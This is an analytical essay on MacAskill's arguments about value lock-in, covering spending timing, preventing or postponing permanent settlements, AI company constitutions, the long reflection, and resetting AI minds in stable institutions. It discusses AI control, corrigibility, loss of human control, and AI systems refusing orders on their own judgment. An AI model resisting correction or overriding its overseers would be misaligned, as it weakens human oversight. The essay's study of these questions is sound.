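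MacAskill also finds it "fishy" to conclude that we live at the most important time in history. A shuffled pack of cards can come out in perfect order, but if it does, it is more likely that nobody shuffled it. Similarly, people who reach this conclusion about their own time should suspect their reasoning. MacAskill quotes Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to unify China because it was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". Qin did unify China, but the dynasty fell about fifteen years later. Many people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the best ways of doing good, held the view he doubted. When he first set out the question in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill 2019), his impression was that many of the people he knew who cared most about the long term would give it more than a 30 per cent chance.

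The base-rate argument seems too strong, however, because we already know that we aren't a random draw from everyone who will ever live. Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far. If a trillion trillion more follow, a randomly chosen person would have about a one in 10 trillion chance of being among the first 100 billion, yet we are among them. Early people could well have more influence. Civilisation still occupies one planet, where a message can reach nearly anybody at once and any given sum is an unusually large share of all wealth. Growth is also unusually fast, and it can't stay that way. If the economy grew by 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10 billion billion times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. MacAskill accepts that these facts should greatly raise our estimate of our own influence. His remaining objection is that they apply almost equally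 to the next few centuries, so they don't show that people should spend now instead of in 2200.

The risk of lock-in is a reason to spend money now rather than save it, because savings may no longer be able to change anything important after lock-in happens. MacAskill counts the annual risk of lock-in as a separate reason for impatience, not as part of a period's influence. So someone can doubt that this is the most influential time in history and still have good reason to hurry.

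How soon donors should spend their money depends on when lock-in is likely to happen. If the chance of lock-in is one in three per century, money saved for 200 years has about a 44 per cent chance of still being useful. By then it would be seven times as large a share of the world's wealth, so saving would be about three times as good as spending now, if each share of wealth could do the same amount of good at either time. Over fifty years, the share would grow by only about 60 per cent, so saving would be worse than spending now if the chance of lock-in in that time were above roughly 40 per cent. Explosive growth after AGI could change these returns completely. Savings might also keep some of their value after lock-in if property rights survived, because their owners could still pay for good things within rules they could no longer change.

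MacAskill's later estimate, that about a third of the variance in the future's value will disappear this century, is hard to reconcile with a very low prior that this century is special. The two claims don't contradict each other, since a century can be pivotal without giving most people much influence. But someone who accepts the later estimate has already judged that the evidence about AI outweighs most of the base-rate argument. His remaining argument for waiting would be that later people will know more, but they can use that knowledge only if lock-in hasn't happened first. MacAskill counts recruiting and preparing people as investment, along with saving money. Those who expect lock-in soon but can't yet tell which actions would help may therefore do best to invest for years instead of centuries.

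## Whether to prevent, shape or postpone a permanent settlement

People preparing for lock-in could try to stop anyone from permanently fixing the world's values, ensure that whatever becomes permanent is good, or postpone the decision. In *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill lists measures of all three kinds, but warns that nobody has vetted them deeply and that many may be misguided or even harmful.

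### Preventing it

The most direct way to prevent lock-in is to stop anyone from becoming strong enough to impose it. Within a democracy, the law could require AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and strict security could limit even senior executives' access to their company's models. Armed forces could buy AI from several suppliers, so that one disloyal model couldn't compromise the whole army. Against existing autocracies, MacAskill suggests export controls, better protection against the theft of model weights, and communication tools that are hard to censor.

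He doesn't want a democracy to dominate the world either, because a government that no longer needs its citizens' labour may not stay democratic. Its allies could guard against this by keeping their part of the AI chip supply chain. Making advanced chips depends on Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, and new factories take a long time to build, so these countries could bargain for a share of control even if the United States had the best AI.

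Prevention requires very little agreement about ethics. A socialist and a libertarian can both want to stop a general from seizing power. But one way to prevent this, helping democracies develop AI faster, may also speed up an arms race. And if several powers survive, continued competition between them may leave them with values that nobody chose.

MacAskill also gives an argument against his own preference for dispersed power. Suppose the value of the future depends on five decisions, and a bad enough mistake in any one of them ruins everything. Score each decision from 0 to 1, with every score equally likely, and let the value of the future be the product of the five scores. If different people make the decisions independently, the expected value is (1/2)^5, or 1/32. If one person makes all five with the same score u, the expected value is the average of u^5, or 1/6. This is more than five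 times as high, although the average score for each decision is the same. On these assumptions, a single ruler could score 28 per cent lower on every decision and still match the dispersed world.

MacAskill finds this intriguing but urges caution because centralised power has a terrible record. The model also leaves out what people fear most about a sole ruler, because its scores cannot fall below zero. A ruler who filled the world with suffering would score no worse than one who left it empty. Whoever wins a struggle for sole power is also unlikely to be an average decision-maker.

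Assadi worries instead that attempts to end competition may not be very tractable. He measures tractability by how much the best reasonable effort would reduce the risk. He suspects it would not reduce it much, because competition is most worrying if decision-makers have little power over history, and in that case their efforts to stop it would probably achieve little. This inference is weaker if AGI gives decision-makers powers they have never had before.

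Trying to prevent an evolutionary future may also be dangerous. Suppose a campaign for world government cut the risk of such a future from 15 to 10 per cent but raised the risk of permanent global tyranny from 2 to 5 per cent. The campaign would be worthwhile if the two outcomes were equally bad, but not if tyranny were twice as bad. Assadi cites Caplan's warning that a worldwide tyranny might be especially stable because it would have no rivals to keep up with. Assadi thinks promoting coordination between countries may be more promising.

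### Shaping it

People who expect lock-in regardless of what they do have more reason to try to shape what becomes permanent. MacAskill distinguishes three main approaches to AI safety. A controlled AI can't do harm even if it tries, a corrigible AI lets people correct it, and a value-aligned AI has the goal of doing good.

MacAskill thinks that concern for the far future makes value alignment more important, for two reasons. If people stay in charge, they will rely on AI advice, and a president with advisers of good character will probably make better decisions than one surrounded by yes-men. If people lose control, an AI that cared about them to some degree might leave them a flourishing society on Earth and do something worthwhile with the rest of space. He concedes that the second reason has limited force, since people who had failed badly enough to lose control would probably also have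 failed to give the AI good values.

He would rather give AI systems a good way of thinking about morality than a finished moral view. A system that reasons with a slightly mistaken method can still use it to find and correct the mistake, whereas one with a slightly mistaken goal has a reason to protect that goal. But he doubts that companies will do this, because they will want models whose moral judgements are predictable and uncontroversial, and a model that might reason its way to new values is harder to control.

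The same choice between values and procedures arises for institutions. If AI progress is fast enough, whoever runs the leading project might end up as something like a world government, and the project's board would make the final decision wherever the project's rules were unclear. Early procedures could last a very long time. Researchers have known for decades of better voting methods than electing the candidate with the most votes, but hardly any major institution uses them, because a new method would change the balance of power.

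Shaping a permanent settlement goes wrong if the people doing it are mistaken about what is good, or about themselves. Someone who decides that responsible people should have more power, and that he is one of them, may want different things once he has that power. MacAskill therefore warns against trying to give one's own values more influence over the future, and prefers aims that other people share.

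In *On the prospects of longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu (2024) doubt that longtermism, the value MacAskill most wants to spread, could ever lock in. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. Persson and Savulescu accept that values can lock in, but think longtermism would first have to become a leading ideal worldwide. They think this is unlikely because people care much more about themselves, their families and the near future than about strangers in distant generations.

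Persson and Savulescu also think good intentions are a poor guide to results. In his 2022 book, MacAskill found some hope in the fact that people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do harm for its own sake. Persson and Savulescu accept this but reply that harm is much easier to do. A driver could kill a crowd on any day but will almost never get a chance to save as many people. People who only want to benefit those close to them may therefore do enormous harm as a side effect or by mistake. If they are right, this counts against ambitious plans to fix good values permanently and in favour of reversible steps.

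Persson and Savulescu's claim about lock-in seems strongest for values that need mass support. After AGI, a small group with loyal AI systems might be able to enforce an ideal that most people found uninspiring. Their remedy is moral enhancement, partly by biological means, to make people less partial. This would also shape values, and a government that could make its citizens less partial could probably make them more obedient too.

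### What AI companies have published

Developers already shape the values of AI systems, and some publish the principles they use. Anthropic released a constitution for its Claude models on 21 January 2026. Mor, Abend and colleagues describe it in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* as an 84-page document written mainly for Claude. According to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, humanity doesn't have to get everything about the transition to powerful AI right, but does have to avoid "irrecoverable mistakes". That priority fits a policy of keeping options open better than an attempt to settle the world's values now.

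The constitution also addresses entrenched power. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes a passage instructing Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The passage compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. The comparison is imperfect because some of ten thousand soldiers may refuse an order that others obey, while ten thousand copies of one model would probably all do the same thing. This safeguard might therefore stop a coup completely or not at all. It also relies on the model's own judgment of which uses of power are illegitimate.

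The red lines in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) rule out persecution and mass surveillance, and one of its principles is that humanity should control how people use AI and how developers shape its behaviour. OpenAI's chief executive has since opposed the concentration of power in a few companies, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company doesn't train its models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, because it would then be judging moral questions for everybody. That is a good reason for restraint, but the more a developer holds back in this way, the more its models may resemble the yes-men that worry MacAskill.

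The companies can rewrite all of this. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) argue in *The Code Is Not the Law* that Anthropic's talk of a constitution may obscure who can shape AI behaviour and who is accountable for it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it is far too early to make the document hard to amend, since it is at best a second draft and circumstances will change rapidly. Both could be right, because a text is a weak check on a company that can freely amend it, but preventing anyone from amending it would make a draft permanent.

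### Postponing it

One way to avoid a permanent settlement is to give laws and institutions an expiry date. Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill proposes that any major new law or institution should lapse unless people reauthorise it. He cites the success of Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members started with interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Other countries were more willing to join the United States in the project because the first terms were temporary.

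Expiry dates may need to change after AGI. If AGI greatly sped up history, twenty calendar years could contain centuries' worth of events. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation, though whoever controlled the computers could bring the deadline forward or delay it. Jefferson's argument also assumes that one generation replaces another. MacAskill suspects that if people stopped dying, we should treat someone's distant future self as a different person, whom the earlier self has no right to bind.

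An expiry date does little if the same power decides on every renewal. A law that comes up for renewal every twenty years and has a 99 per cent chance of passing each time will last 2,000 years on average. MacAskill also warns that factions might spend huge resources to gain influence before each renewal.

MacAskill also suggests delaying the settlement of space and the large-scale use of its resources. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so the first country or company to capture much of it could outgrow all the others without fighting. He thinks that, at present, whoever takes resources in space will probably keep them. A 2015 American law already lets citizens and companies own what they extract from asteroids. MacAskill passes on Ord's suggestion that new space laws should make travel beyond the solar system, or claims to anything there, conditional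 on international agreement. Hardly anyone would object to such a clause now, because few people expect it to matter.

Other rules could take effect only once the space economy had reached 1 per cent of the Earth's. If the space economy then doubled every six months and the Earth's stayed the same size, governments would have about three years and four months to act before the two were equal. A country that ignored the rules might by then be too strong to stop.

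The most general form of delay would be slowing the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. The leading country could leave computing power spread among its companies, since pooling it would roughly triple the amount available for the largest training runs. It could also keep human decisions essential to research. But each country has a reason to race ahead if it expects the other to slow down. MacAskill hopes that China and the United States could detect and respond to each other's cheating, so that cooperation would benefit both over many rounds. That works only if they can respond before the cheater's lead becomes decisive.

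He also argues that the leader should prefer a guaranteed 80 per cent of a very large pie to an 80 per cent chance of all of it. Most politicians probably would, because they would gain little from the last fifth. A fanatic who wanted as many galaxies as possible would be indifferent between the two.

Delay can also make a permanent settlement harder to prevent. A country can slow down safely only if it is well ahead or has an enforceable agreement, and either might leave a single power in charge. MacAskill therefore prefers the lead to be held by a coalition of democracies, a fully global project, or a country in which power is spread among several companies.

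A long delay might start as a short one. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) imagines that the leading country pauses its most advanced AI work for a month, then decides it needs another month, then several more. Or it might invite every country to a one-month convention on a constitution for the world after AGI, and the delegates might agree only on temporary rules for a year. By "viatopia" he means a society on course for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like.

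Suppose each extension doubles the length of the previous pause. After a first pause of one month, it would take ten extensions to cover a century. If each had an 80 per cent chance of approval, the chance that all ten would be approved is about 11 per cent, and at 95 per cent it is about 60 per cent. MacAskill compares this process to lock-in escape velocity, but a commenter on his post points out that people who are reflecting may change their minds about whether to continue, unlike a ruler who extends his rule and wants the same thing throughout. The same commenter notes that constitutions lasting a month, then a year, then longer could amount to gradual lock-in. Another commenter worries that opponents will resist even a short pause if its supporters say openly that they hope it will grow.

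### The long reflection

The most ambitious proposal for delay is the long reflection. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes a description of it as a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which civilisation works out what is ultimately of value before taking an irreversible step, such as spreading to the stars. Ord has suggested that it last centuries or more, and MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years.

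On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked MacAskill whether a thousand more years of change might make today's values worse, if they are partly the result of good luck. MacAskill replied that moral progress isn't a random walk, because good arguments have some influence on what people believe, though he thinks that influence is weak.

A weak influence can outweigh stronger random ones over time if it keeps pushing in the same direction. Suppose that each decade, argument improves values by one unit and chance moves them ten units either way. After t decades, argument has contributed t units, while the random moves typically add up to about 10√t. The two are equal after a thousand years, but after 100,000 years argument has contributed ten times as much. This supports a very long reflection, provided that the other influences are random. Propaganda or self-interest could also push steadily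 in one direction, so the reflection would have to keep them weaker than argument. Reflection might also leave people disagreeing, as discussed in "The case that reflection or endless change will decide".

Hanson (2021) argues in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* that a long reflection would be worse than the danger it is meant to prevent. He argues that small local choices add up within a few decades to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. A government would have to intrude into ordinary life far more to prevent such changes for centuries than to prevent nuclear war or pandemics. People would get used to a static world of moral discussion, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

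Hanson's point about vetoes is hard to avoid. If twenty blocs must all agree to stop once the reflection has served its purpose, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance of stopping is only about 12 per cent. If all twenty instead had to agree to renew the reflection, any impatient bloc could end it too soon. A majority vote would avoid both problems, but it would let 51 per cent take an irreversible step against the wishes of the other 49.

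His point about intrusion applies less to a period of reflection that allowed most changes and forbade only a few, such as unlimited copying or unapproved settlement of space. But reversibility is a matter of degree, so somebody would have to decide which changes would be too hard to undo.

### The lock-in paradox

In his 2022 book, MacAskill acknowledged that people need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He called this the lock-in paradox. Without limits, the ideologies best at war and conquest would eventually suppress the rest. His suggestions included protecting free speech and setting international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops one firm from dominating a market.

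Persson and Savulescu see a difficulty with the paradox, which requires people to lock in mainly tolerance. A tolerant society may let in attitudes opposed to tolerance, and the intolerant side might then win and impose the lock-in that the society meant to prevent.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson argues that a central power strong enough to protect a long reflection, or to limit competition between nations, is also strong enough to freeze values, and he complains that MacAskill doesn't consider this risk. He suspects that many people want such regulation because they believe they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose a fair competition, though he doesn't think this is MacAskill's motive. He allows that more deliberation probably wouldn't hurt, but he doubts that expert deliberation has ever done much to change morals.

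The Forethought report by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describes an institution that could resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Its AI army would carry out the result of any fair vote and resist anyone who tried to change the law in another way. The founders would need some of the techniques that could preserve a fixed creed, but would have to leave out any that blocked progress.

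Deciding which changes should count as endorsed is harder. A vote requires deciding who can vote. Suppose a million digital people have the vote and double their numbers every week. After thirteen weeks there would be about eight billion of them, roughly as many as there are humans now. If they are persons, it seems unjust to exclude them, but if every copy counts, whoever copies themselves fastest would control the result. The founders would have to choose a rule, and anyone it excluded could not vote to change it.

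An institution open to argument also has to distinguish persuasion from manipulation. It could give several copies of a mind the same arguments in different orders and distrust any conclusion that depended on the order. This test doesn't favour any particular conclusion. It would catch some tricks, but not a bad argument that was persuasive in every order.

Voters might also decide to abolish voting. If elections took place every four years and each carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of this, democracy would have about an 8 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years. A rule that no vote could end voting would remove this risk by making one value permanent. A compromise might require five separate votes spread over a century, so that voters couldn't abolish democracy during a single bad decade.

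So founders could draw the line, but not neutrally, because they would have to judge who counts as a person and what counts as fair persuasion. Keeping these judgements few and letting later generations amend them slowly would be much better than fixing a whole creed, but it would only partly answer Hanson. An army that faithfully enforces every vote could also enforce a final vote, so people would still need a way to check that nobody had changed its orders.

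### Minds that an institution resets

The methods for keeping such an institution stable might also wrong the minds inside it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that frequent resetting and some kinds of testing would raise severe ethical problems if done to humans, and that AI systems might matter morally too. They leave the question open, noting that what harms a human may not harm a very different mind, and that designers may be able to build systems that this treatment doesn't harm. They also want to know whether people who ignore these ethical problems could build a stable institution.

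A system that starts every morning from the same state loses a day's memories. That loss might be trivial for a tax program but close to death for a mind that had made friends and plans. A million such systems would be reset 365 million times a year, so even a small chance that each reset is a serious harm could add up to a catastrophe. A simulated crisis may do a different wrong by frightening a mind that believes it is real, whether or not anyone later erases the memory. Designers might create minds that don't object to any of this, but if the designers trained them not to object, the lack of objection isn't good evidence that the treatment is harmless. MacAskill expects companies to train AI systems not to ask for rights, so that the companies can keep owning them.

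Some protections might be fairly easy to provide, such as letting a system ask to be turned off or avoiding tests that cause distress. But a general right not to be reset would remove one of the main defences against drift. MacAskill warns that giving AI systems too many rights too early could make a loss of human control more likely. He also thinks any decisions about AI rights should be explicitly temporary for now, because people aren't yet wise enough to know which decisions are right.

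The problem is worse if digital minds can vote. A government that could reset these voters to the opinions they held a year earlier would control the result of an election, even if it counted every ballot honestly. An institution that relied on votes to bring about change would have to stop resetting its voters, and would then lose this protection against drift in the minds whose opinions mattered most.

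### Who gets to choose

Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, objects to the whole undertaking on political grounds. He thinks MacAskill and his movement presume to act, at least in part, as humanity's legislators, without authority or consent from people now alive. MacAskill wants open-minded, exploratory values to guide the future. Schliesser replies that accepting deep moral disagreement also means tolerating people who are closed-minded or morally cautious. He argues that many of them would find some of MacAskill's aims repugnant, and that being implicated in ends that violate one's conscience is a very bad fate. He expects indignation and political resistance. In an earlier post, *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, he also criticises MacAskill for neglecting the institutions that prevent empire and keep cultures diverse.

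MacAskill's 2025 proposals partly address the earlier criticism, since many of them are meant to stop any one power from dominating. The objection about consent is harder to answer. Nobody can ask future people for permission, but doing nothing would also impose an outcome on them, such as a galaxy that belongs to whoever settled it first.

The objection is still stronger against some measures than others. A religious conservative gives up little if a treaty expires after twenty years or if the army's robots refuse to join a coup, but she might give up a lot if her AI adviser tried to guide her gently towards more enlightened aims, as MacAskill hopes such advisers will.
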